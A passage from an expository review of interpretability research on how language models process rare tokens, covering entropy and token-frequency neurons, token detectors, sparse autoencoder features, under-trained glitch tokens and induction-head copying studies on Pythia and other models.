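Later work supports this account. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) replaced LayerNorm in GPT-2 models with a fixed linear step, which disabled the entropy neurons. The models became overconfident, and the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so these neurons don't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence.

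Token-frequency neurons act on the scores directly. If fₜ is a token's share of the training text, define

vₜ = log fₜ − (average of log f over the vocabulary)

A token-frequency neuron adds roughly a · vₜ to each token's score, where a depends on the neuron's activation and output weights. This multiplies each token's probability by the token's frequency fₜ raised to the power a, and softmax then rescales the results to add up to 1. The neuron makes common tokens more likely when a is positive and rare tokens more likely when a is negative.

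Suppose the vocabulary consists of "the", "stone" and "basalt", which occur in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1. Their values of vₜ are 2.30, 0 and −2.30. The table shows three changes to the same starting prediction.

| Token | Share of text | Initial prediction | a = −0.5 | a = +0.5 | All scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 90.1% | 98.0% | 93.3% | 99.4% | 85.4% |
| stone | 9.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 0.6% | 11.9% |
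| basalt | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.95% | 0.01% | 2.7% |

With a = −0.5, the neuron suppresses the common token "the", which moves the prediction towards the overall frequencies because the model initially gave "the" too much probability. Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron of this kind, number 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M. They infer that the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. From a different starting prediction, the same change can have the opposite effect. In a geology text where the model gave the three tokens 40%, 20% and 40%, it would produce 8%, 13% and 79%, much further from the overall frequencies.

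To identify these neurons, the team compared the effect of ablating a neuron normally with the effect of ablating it while holding the scores' component along v fixed. For the five neurons they examined most closely in Pythia-410M, holding that component fixed substantially reduced ablation's effect on the loss. They also found token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

### Whether plateau neurons are general adjusters

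In the example, the neuron with a = −0.5 changes the loss on "basalt" by 2.25 and the loss on "the" by 0.05. Halving all the scores changes these losses by 3.31 and 0.14. Liu and colleagues rank neurons by the average size of such changes on rare tokens, so a neuron with either effect could rank highly even if it carries no signal that a rare token is coming next.

The loss is more sensitive to changes at low probabilities, which affects all neurons alike, but general adjusters have an additional effect on rare tokens. A token-frequency neuron changes a token's log-probability in proportion to the gap between the token's log frequency and that of the tokens the model currently rates most likely. An entropy neuron does so in proportion to the gap in scores. Both gaps are usually widest when the correct token is rare. An ordinary neuron that adds 1 to the score of a few tokens has no such additional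 effect. Ranking neurons by their effect on rare-token loss would therefore move adjusters up much more than ranking them by their effect on common-token loss, and would place them above other neurons. That could produce the pattern in the Liu papers, a plateau for rare tokens and none for common ones.

Some of the plateau neurons could plausibly be token-frequency neurons. Liu and colleagues took their ablation method from Stolfo and colleagues, and both teams studied the last layer of Pythia-410M, where neuron 417 promotes rare tokens. Neither team reports whether the two sets share neurons. Stolfo and colleagues highlight only five token-frequency neurons in that model, while the plateau has about 70 neurons, so those five could account for only part of it.

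Liu concludes that common tokens do not activate plateau neurons, which would count against this explanation. But the influence curves measure changes in loss, not activation, and a neuron active on every token could still change the loss mainly on rare ones. A better test would rank the neurons again with σ(x) and the frequency component held fixed. If the plateau disappeared, its neurons would be general adjusters, but if it remained, they would be doing something more specific to the tokens concerned.

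### Neurons that respond to one token or phrase

Other neurons respond almost exclusively to one or a few tokens. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons output exactly zero unless their input is positive, which makes active neurons easy to identify. The team called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and each of those tokens activated it at least 95% of the time.

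The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, all in the first half of its layers. Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary, and each layer covers mostly different tokens from earlier layers. Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Larger models also have more neurons that respond to particular pairs or triples of tokens.

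A detector's output weights often raise the scores of likely next words and lower the score of the word that triggered it. For example, the "weather" neuron raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers that of "weather". More than 80% of the detectors lower the scores of their own triggers. Voita and colleagues argue that this helps convert a representation of the current word into a prediction of the next. They inferred this from weights and activations without ablating the detectors, so they did not show that the model needs them.

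The published examples include detectors for common words such as "he", "school" and "title", so a detector for a single token isn't necessarily specific to rare tokens. The study doesn't sort detectors by token frequency, and its sample of about 5 million tokens would miss many rare tokens.

The same problem affects the "dead" neurons, which never became active on a larger sample of more than 20 million tokens. They make up over 70% of some layers in the largest model. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A detector for a token that occurs once per 100 million tokens would have about an 82% chance of looking dead. The dead neurons could therefore be unused capacity or many rare-pattern detectors, and counting them doesn't show which.

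### Single-token features and token frequency

A detector can also be spread over many neurons, in which case a sparse autoencoder may find it as a feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.9 million features from six models. It counted a feature as single-token if, among the feature's 20 strongest activations, the second was at most 70% of the first, at least 60% came from forms of one word, and the top token was a whole word. In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 features qualified, and 331 of those were in the first layer.

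The study compares the first-layer features with "polysemantic" features, which respond to several tokens. In the table, rank 1 is the most frequent token. The last column shows how the 331 features are divided among the tokens in each band of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary.

| Frequency rank | Single-token features | Polysemantic features | Single-token features per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
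| Top 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% | 2.4 |
| Below 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% | 0.2 |

Cho and colleagues call the middle band a "Goldilocks zone". They suggest that its tokens are common enough to get their own representation, while rare tokens share representations and very common ones depend more on context. The last column supports only the claim about rare tokens. The number of features per token drops roughly tenfold below rank 10,000. The most common tokens have almost as many features each as those in the middle band, and that difference is based on about 19 features.

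On this evidence, a rare token is less likely than a common one to have its own feature. But this result depends heavily on the definition of a single-token feature. Without the whole-word condition, the number of single-token features in GPT-2 Small rises from 364 to 4,227, and the frequency figures don't include any of the additional features.

For the causal tests, Cho and colleagues selected features differently, by how closely a feature's direction matches a token's embedding. They subtracted each selected feature from the residual stream wherever it was active and measured the model's score for the feature's token. The score fell more than it did with matched control features in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and autoencoder. Subtracting features in early layers disrupted the following layers more, while subtracting them in late layers had larger direct effects on the output.

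Most of these effects are small. In six of the seven sets of autoencoders that covered all or nearly all of a model's layers, the median fall was less than 0.03, which would lower the token's odds by under 3%. The score is also an odd test of how a model understands a token. At the word "Manhattan", it is the score for a second "Manhattan" coming next, so a lower score doesn't show that the model has become worse at continuing a sentence about Manhattan.

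The results by word type give no sign that rarer words rely more on their own features. Removing a feature lowered the score by an average of 0.22 for function words such as "of" and 0.063 for content nouns, which are typically much less frequent. The study did not compare rare and common tokens directly, so this is only a rough indication.

### Why a missing feature may reflect the tool

Sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare concepts because their training favours the features that most reduce total error. If two concepts cause the same error per occurrence when left out, but one appears a hundred times as often, a feature for it reduces total error a hundred times as much.

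In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders of several sizes on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that rarer concepts generally needed a larger autoencoder before they got a feature. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. The model evidently had information about the other boroughs that the autoencoder did not isolate.

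Cho and colleagues' results vary with the tool in similar ways. Widening the autoencoder for GPT-2 Small eightfold raised the share of single-token features from 0.8% to 1.48%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation-based definition yielded almost no single-token features, while comparing directions with embeddings yielded 2,872 in the same autoencoders. Causal effects also vary with the autoencoder. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's score by 0.38 with one autoencoder and by 2.72 with another.

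Analysing the weights avoids some of these problems, because a rare token has a row in the unembedding matrix however seldom it appears in a sample. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weight vector into directions that each affect a small set of tokens. Removing one direction suppressed the neuron's response to some inputs but not to others. A neuron can therefore detect one group of tokens while also serving several other functions, and counts of fully dedicated neurons will miss it. However, the search kept returning to some of the rarest tokens because their embeddings have extreme lengths, so the team had to exclude them.

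### Tokens that training barely touched

Those excluded tokens are the rarest. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another, so some tokens hardly appear in training. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. Such tokens can trigger garbled or unrelated output, so they are called "glitch tokens". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of the problem in two newer models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

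*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) showed how to find under-trained tokens from a model's embeddings. In models with separate input and output embeddings, an unseen token's input embedding stays near its small initial value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. An unusually short input embedding therefore suggests that a token is under-trained. A token's output embedding, which is its row of the unembedding matrix, changes at every training step even if the token is unseen, because training lowers the scores of incorrect tokens. The output embeddings of unseen tokens all receive similar updates, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. The method averages the output embeddings of some tokens known to be unused and searches for other tokens whose output embeddings are close to that average.

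Land and Bartolo then asked each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens and confirmed those that never received a probability of at least 1%. In OLMo, this method found 175 of the 191 tokens that failed when they tested almost the whole vocabulary. Confirmed tokens usually make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among them in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both use the same tokenizer, presumably because the models were trained on different data.

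In OLMo, the embedding measures track how often a token appeared in training across the whole range of frequencies, so under-trained tokens look like the end of a continuum. However, their output embeddings share a common direction. Land and Bartolo suggest that this direction lets a model use a single constant component of the residual stream to give very low scores to all tokens that are never correct. That would be a mechanism specific to unseen tokens, but its function would be to keep them out of the output.

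Less is known about what happens when a glitch token appears in the input. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), the detection method GlitchProber revealed that such tokens produce unusual attention patterns and unusual activity in the middle layers. A malformed embedding would disturb later layers even if they performed their usual computation, so these results don't necessarily mean that glitch tokens take a separate route. Poorly trained embeddings might also explain the erratic behaviour that led Liu and colleagues to exclude the rarest tokens.

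Tang and colleagues provide a more informative test because they changed the input, not the model. They replaced each glitch token with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same text. Across ten models, this fixed 85% of the tokens on which a model had failed at least one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. Text following a glitch token also became 3.8% more predictable. The later layers can evidently process many of these strings when given well-trained embeddings, so much of the problem is in how the glitch token is represented at the input.

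The 85% overstates how many under-trained tokens this explains. By the three-task standard, 17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are glitch tokens, far more than Land and Bartolo's method would identify. Many well-trained tokens presumably fail the spelling or counting task because a token's embedding doesn't directly show its letters. Splitting a word into shorter pieces makes both tasks easier whether or not the original token had enough training. Tang and colleagues also searched for the best replacement for each token, whereas simply undoing the last merge that formed each one fixed only 37% of glitch tokens in Llama and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B.

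## Induction heads: copying what followed an earlier occurrence

Induction heads can copy a word from earlier in the same text, which lets a model predict a word it has barely learned. They are a plausible mechanism for handling rare inputs because a surname or chemical name that is rare across the training text often appears many times in the few documents that contain it.

### How two heads complete a repeated name

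Suppose a text begins "Tavrin was late. Tavrin", and the tokenizer splits this invented surname into "Tav" and "rin". At the second "Tav", the model has to predict "rin", and nothing in its training favours that continuation.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers that can copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. If "Tav" is followed by "rin", for example, the position of the first "rin" then also carries the information that the previous token was "Tav". In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token with the previous-token information stored at earlier positions.

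| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Matches the current "Tav"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tav | none | no |
| 2 | rin | after "Tav" | yes |
| 3 | was | after "rin" | no |
| 4 | late | after "was" | no |
| 5 | . | after "late" | no |
| 6 | Tav (current) | after "." | no |

Only position 2 matches, so the induction head puts most of its attention there. It copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "rin" as the next token.

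The two heads also depend on other parts of the model. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, traced the circuit in a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. A previous-token head has to attend by position, whatever the tokens are. The one they examined relied on a constant vector that the first layer's MLP adds at every position. Setting that MLP's output to zero cut the head's average attention to the preceding token from 0.99 to 0.03 and disabled the induction head as well. Replacing the output with its average restored both heads.

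### The induction score

To find induction heads, researchers usually show a model a random sequence of N tokens twice in a row. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define a head's induction score as

score = (1 / (N − 1)) × sum of a(i, i − N + 1) for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In the sequence A B C D A B C D, N is 4, so the formula averages the weights from position 5 to 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. If those weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Fittschen and colleagues got a score of about 0.006 from an untrained model with sequences of 128 tokens, and they count a head as an induction head above 0.3.

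The induction score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured both properties in models during training and found that the two appear at about the same time, so a high induction score is usually a good sign of copying.

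How well the score measures copying of rare tokens depends on how the random sequence is chosen. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) draws tokens uniformly. In a vocabulary of 50,000, only 2% of such a sample would come from the 1,000 most common tokens, so the score mostly reflects uncommon ones. Bajaj and colleagues instead use 1,000 common tokens. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) excludes the most and least frequent 4% of the vocabulary. Because the score is an average, a head could also score highly while failing on a small share of tokens.

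### Why the rule should work for any token

Olsson and colleagues point out that the rule holds whatever the two tokens are, unlike a memorised table of which token follows which. A table of all pairs of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would need about 2.5 billion entries, and most of those pairs would never occur in training. An induction head uses the same weights to compare every token with every mark, so in principle a pair that never occurred in training should be as easy to copy as a common one.

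The circuit still depends on the embeddings. The repeated token ("Tav") must have an embedding distinct enough to match, and the copied token ("rin") must have an output embedding that lets its score rise. Tokens that were barely trained may lack either, so copying can fail for the rarest tokens, as it did for Land and Bartolo's under-trained ones.

Induction heads can also use partial matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers trained on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on the last k tokens. It proved that a two-layer induction circuit can weight each earlier position by how well the tokens before it match the current ones. Suppose k is 2 and each matching token adds 2 to the exponent of a position's weight. A full match then gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, a half match e², or about 7, and a complete mismatch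 1. If the exact pair of tokens has not appeared before, the half matches have the most influence on the prediction. Trained models developed the attention patterns that the proof predicts. The same circuit can thus handle both familiar and unfamiliar contexts.

### The original evidence in small and large models

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021. They studied models without MLPs, which are simple enough to analyse almost completely from their weights. Induction heads appeared in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, as one would expect if an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

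A year later, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning means using earlier text to improve predictions without changing the weights. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th token of a text and the 50th. Their study covered 34 models and included more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

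The evidence for small models was causal. Removing the induction heads from models without MLPs eliminated most of their in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, removing the heads showed that they contribute to in-context learning, but the team rated the evidence that they account for most of it as only medium.

For large models, the argument that induction heads drive in-context learning rested mainly on timing. Early in training, in-context learning improves sharply over a short period, and induction heads form in that period. Architectural changes that shifted when the heads could form also shifted when the improvement happened. Some heads that copied literal repeats also seemed to handle looser patterns, such as matching a word with its translation. The paper calls this evidence correlational. Anything else that develops in the same period would fit the timing equally well. *Understanding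 AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs.

### Function vector heads

Much in-context learning can't be done by copying. If a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the right continuation is "small", which does not appear in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which two research teams had independently discovered. Function vector heads carry a summary of the task the examples demonstrate, which here is "give the opposite".

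To score a head, the researcher records its average output over many intact prompts for one task. The next step is to shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and to insert the saved average:

function vector score = P(correct answer, with the saved output inserted) − P(correct answer, without it)

both measured on the shuffled prompts. A high score means that this one head's output is enough to recover part of the lost task.

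Yin and Steinhardt compared the highest-scoring 2% of heads for induction with the highest-scoring 2% for function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But in most of the models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the reverse was also true. Removing the top induction heads could therefore damage the function vector mechanism too. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one type while sparing the top 2% of the other.

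In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads reduced it substantially. But the difference in loss between early and late tokens, the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast in three further models. The early work was therefore right that induction heads help models use earlier text, but it overstated their role in learning a task from examples.

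The two types of head are also connected in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps the model develop the more abstract mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads out. This second explanation does not easily account for why function vector heads with low induction scores matter so much.

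### Ablations in newer models

The evidence for induction heads is much stronger when the task is only to continue a repeated pattern. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen2.5 models on sequences of random tokens. A simplified version of the task uses three chunks, "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", in random order. After "c", the next token is "a" in one chunk and "b" in another, so the model has to use what came before "c". When all induction heads were removed, the accuracy of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion model stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

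The sequences were arbitrary, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right earlier occurrence, with help from other heads. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues removed a head that attends to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but seldom to those in the right kind of chunk.

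A single repeated word has a much weaker effect. Bajaj and colleagues gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words followed by a repeat of one from the middle. In several models, the word that had followed it in the list became more likely than the others, and removing 100 induction heads largely eliminated this preference. But the word's probability was low throughout. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.4% with one head removed and 0.02% with 100 removed. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, it was below 0.1% in both cases.

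Copying also depends on more heads than the induction score identifies. In GPT-2 Small, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) attributes 60.8% of the benefit from repetition to five induction heads. Disabling a group of 30 heads that includes those five removed 94.7% of the benefit, against a median of 1.9% for comparable random groups. Most of the other 25 heads have almost no effect individually. The group is about a fifth of the model's 144 heads, a large circuit for such a simple rule.

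Doan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to classify short strings as patterned, like "XHXH", or unpatterned, like "ZEWF", after ten examples. Removing three or more induction heads lowered the share of patterned strings that the model recognised by about 76 percentage points. Removing three heads also improved the results on unpatterned strings, so part of the drop may be a shift towards answering "unpatterned" rather than a loss of pattern recognition. The team also didn't separate induction heads from function vector heads, which matters because the model learns this task from examples.

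### The role of MLPs in copying

Neurons are involved as well as attention heads. Doan and colleagues also looked for "repetition neurons", which become more active when a model starts to repeat itself. Switching off up to 250 of these in the last fifth of Llama's layers lowered recognition of patterned strings by as much as 60 points. Doing the same in early and middle layers had only a modest effect.

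Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, compared heads and MLPs in eight small models by removing the head with the highest induction score and, separately, the whole MLP in the same layer. Removing the MLP had about as large an effect as removing the head, or a larger one. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP reduced his measure of copying by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. Removing the head had a clear effect in three OPT and Pythia models but a weak one in the GPT-2 family, even though all eight models had a head with an induction score above 0.86.

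This comparison is slightly uneven because the MLP is an entire block, while the head is one of several in its layer. Removing an MLP can also disrupt copying even if the MLP plays no part in the copying computation. In the model that Fittschen and colleagues studied, zeroing the first MLP disabled both kinds of head only because it removed a constant. Saldaña Ulloa would need to repeat his test with average values to rule out a similar effect. His results still show that a head's induction score is a poor guide to how much a model depends on that head.

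Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the training data. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without short snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice, and used the same compute for all models of a given size. The snippets reliably increased induction activity but did not reliably improve learning from examples. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with snippets averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks, and the model trained on ordinary text alone averaged 24.2. The model trained on ordinary text alone did best on a set of simple tasks such as capitalising words.

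Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt performance more than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz infer that ordinary text concentrates copying in fewer, more important heads, while the snippets spread it over redundant ones. Some of the removed heads may also have carried function vectors, in which case the results would overstate the importance of copying itself.

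### Training data that produce copying

If induction heads don't store particular tokens, it is less obvious why training produces them. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that rare items can be part of the reason. They trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters, each with a label that stayed the same throughout training. Every sequence contained eight labelled images, followed by a query image for the model to label. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight, so the model could take the label from the sequence or recall it from its weights. In the other sequences, the characters were random, so the model usually had to recall the label.

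Two tests then distinguished between using the examples and relying on memory. The first used characters the model had never seen, with labels assigned at random for each sequence, so the model could learn the labels only from the examples. The second used familiar characters that did not appear among the examples, so the model had to remember their labels.

A larger share of bursty sequences improved learning from the examples and weakened memory. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same two effects. Learning from the examples required both bursts and many characters. A model has few chances to memorise a rare item, but if the item comes in bursts, its label is often available nearby.

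In these experiments all characters were about equally common. Chan and colleagues then made the frequencies follow Zipf's law, with 12,800 characters. At roughly the skew of natural language, the model memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from examples. Its average accuracy from memory on all other characters was at chance, though the average could hide a few that it did memorise. The model seems to use memory for common characters and context for rare ones, but "rare" would then include the 11th most common character, which makes up about 0.9% of the data. In the experiments without this skew, learning from examples worked slightly better for characters from the training set than for new ones, so it was not confined to unfamiliar characters.

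Chan and colleagues measured behaviour and did not identify the heads responsible. Aoyama and colleagues looked for induction heads directly, in models trained on English and on artificial languages. The number of training steps before the heads emerge depends on the batch size B and the length C of each text:

steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference in the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that the heads start to form at about step 390. This fits reasonably well with Yin and Steinhardt's figure of around step 1,000, which is based on only eight checkpoints.

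Whether induction heads form depends on repetition in the training data. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token in artificial text repeats one from earlier in the same text, and how reliably the same token follows it each time. Reliability matters more. According to their fitted boundary, if 10% of tokens are repeats, the same token has to follow about 37% of the time for the heads to form. If only 1% are repeats, the required rate rises to about 89%.

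Induction heads formed even when all 10,000 tokens were equally common, as long as repetition was frequent and reliable and each token affected which one came next. A Zipf-like distribution mattered only near the boundary between conditions where the heads formed and conditions where they didn't. In one setting near that boundary, they formed only in text that had both Zipf-like frequencies and groups of similar words. A long tail of rare words can therefore encourage copying, but repetition is the basic requirement.

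Other experiments suggest that models learn to copy because of the data, and don't depend on a particular set of heads to do it. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), some models penalised for using the usual induction attention pattern still learned to repeat random sequences, by reading the information from neighbouring positions instead. Resetting the weights of induction heads during training led the model to form even more of them. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models.

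Learning from context can also fade. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer models on a task similar to Chan's, with two labelled images before each query. The models first used the labels in the sequence. Later they used labels they had memorised, but only if the right label also appeared somewhere in the sequence. The induction heads in the second layer hardly changed during this switch and became part of the new strategy, while the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead.

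Singh and colleagues prevented the switch by making one of the labelled images identical to the query. Previously, that image had only shown the same character. A repeated token in text is also identical to its earlier occurrence, which may be why copying lasts in language models. In the Pythia models, average induction scores level off or decline slightly after their initial rise.

### Whether induction heads are specialised for rare inputs

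The clearest evidence comes from the main experiment by Fittschen and colleagues, who trained a model on one body of text, then replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and unembedding and continued training on English. In three such runs from the same trained model, the induction heads were in nearly the same positions, with an average overlap of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three runs from a single untrained model had no overlap.

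In one version, the first body of text contained only part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb". The overlap was 0.87. Heads that had formed on a few dozen grammatical tags later copied English words from a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens. They could not have been specific to rare words, because they had formed before the model had seen any words.

The team also moved the circuit alone, copying the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an untrained model. After 30 million words of English, this model gained 79% of the benefit of the full first stage, compared with 37% when six random heads replaced those six. A circuit the team built by hand, without copying any trained weights, did as well as the fully trained model. The benefit therefore came from the copying operation and required no knowledge of particular tokens.

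The operation is at least partly selective. Saldaña Ulloa found that removing the top induction head from Pythia-160M barely changed the model's preference for real words over impossible letter strings. There is also a known route by which one component of the circuit supplies another, which nobody has demonstrated for the plateau neurons. But the circuit depends on repetition, not rarity. An induction head doesn't help predict "Tavrin" the first time the name appears, and it can help with a common phrase as soon as the phrase recurs. Rare words may still benefit more, because a model has fewer other ways to predict them.

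In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a division between kinds of input. Besides ordinary induction heads, which copy one token at a time, they identified heads that copy the meaning of whole words and also help with translation. The two groups work in parallel and largely independently. Without the ordinary heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly, and they could no longer copy nonsense tokens reliably. An invented name like "Tavrin" has no learned meaning for the word-level heads to copy, so copying it would depend on the ordinary heads alone. But this division depends on whether the model has learned a meaning for a word, and it has done so for many rare words.

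## The same copying task with rare and common words

If induction heads work the same way for every token, models should copy rare words as reliably as common ones. Two studies from the Technical University of Darmstadt tested this on Pythia models. The first measured how copying accuracy changes with word frequency. The second extracted separate circuits for rarer and more common words and checked whether the circuits do different things.

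### Copying accuracy by token index

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built prompts from random tokens: a prefix, a target, some filler and then the prefix again. With a five-token prefix, the pattern is

A B C D E T (filler) A B C D E → T

Such random sequences almost certainly never occurred in training, so a model can find T only by using the earlier part of the sequence. When the sequences were made of common English words, with a ten-token prefix and ten tokens of filler, every Pythia model from 410 million to 12 billion parameters copied T correctly 98.6% to 99.9% of the time.

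The team then drew tokens from different parts of the vocabulary. They used a token's index number as a stand-in for its frequency, because counting every token in a web-scale corpus takes a lot of computation and many developers don't release their training data. These models' tokenizers build their vocabularies by merging the most frequent pairs of adjacent pieces first, so tokens with low index numbers tend to be common. Across 51 ranges of about 1,000 tokens each, accuracy fell as the index rose. The correlation was −0.70 in Pythia-1.4B and −0.76 in Pythia-12B, and Llama models showed the same trend.

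The gap was widest around step 1,000, when copying first appeared, narrowed until about step 20,000, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended. It was about the same size in all the models with 410M parameters or more. Niu and colleagues conclude that copying is not a symbolic algorithm that works equally well for any token.

Accuracy could fall on rare tokens even if a single circuit handles all tokens, because that circuit would make more mistakes with tokens that have poor embeddings. The index also reflects more than frequency. The models did better on whole English words than on any of the 51 ranges, including the first, which should contain many of the most frequent tokens. The ranges mix words with fragments and symbols, so the kind of token evidently matters too.

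### Frequency bands with matched words

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured word frequency directly by counting every token in the Pile, the corpus of about 300 billion tokens on which the Pythia models trained. They kept only tokens that are whole words in unaccented Latin letters and divided them into bands, each spanning a 3.5-fold range of frequency. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the team used only lowercase words and gave each band the same mix of word lengths. That left 703 words in each of four bands.

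Every prompt has a five-word prefix, a target, ten words of filler and the prefix again, with all the words from the same frequency band. The table shows how often the complete models copied the target correctly.

| Band | Occurrences per million tokens | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3 to 4.5 | 30.1% | 92.9% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 95.9% |
| Medium | 4.5 to 15 | 40.0% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
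| High | 15 to 54 | 50.2% | 96.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Very high | 54 to 186 | 67.0% | 96.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Frequency has a large effect in the smallest model, but the other four are close to the ceiling in every band. These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier study. The second study uses only whole words, the kind of token that Niu and colleagues' larger models copied almost perfectly. It also leaves out the rarest tokens. Even a word in the low band occurs at least 390,000 times in training, which is enough to train its embedding well. Finally, a correlation of −0.76 indicates that accuracy falls steadily with the index, but it doesn't measure how far accuracy falls.

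Each of the four larger models is still 1 to 4 points less accurate in the low band than in the very high band, although none of these differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested a "very low" band of words that occur 0.4 to 1.3 times per million. Only 97 of its words are lowercase, too few to match for length. The four larger models scored between 87.1% and 98.2% on these words.

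Near-ceiling accuracy makes circuits easier to compare. If a model failed on half the rare words, its rare-word circuit might look different from its common-word circuit only because the model was doing the task badly. This is a problem for Pythia-70M but much less so for the other models.

### Finding a circuit by pruning edges

Automated circuit discovery treats a model as a network of attention heads and MLPs. An edge carries one component's output to a later component. Pythia-70M has 1,324 edges, and Pythia-1.4B has 80,581. The method used here, ACDC, starts with every edge and removes those that seem unnecessary for the task.

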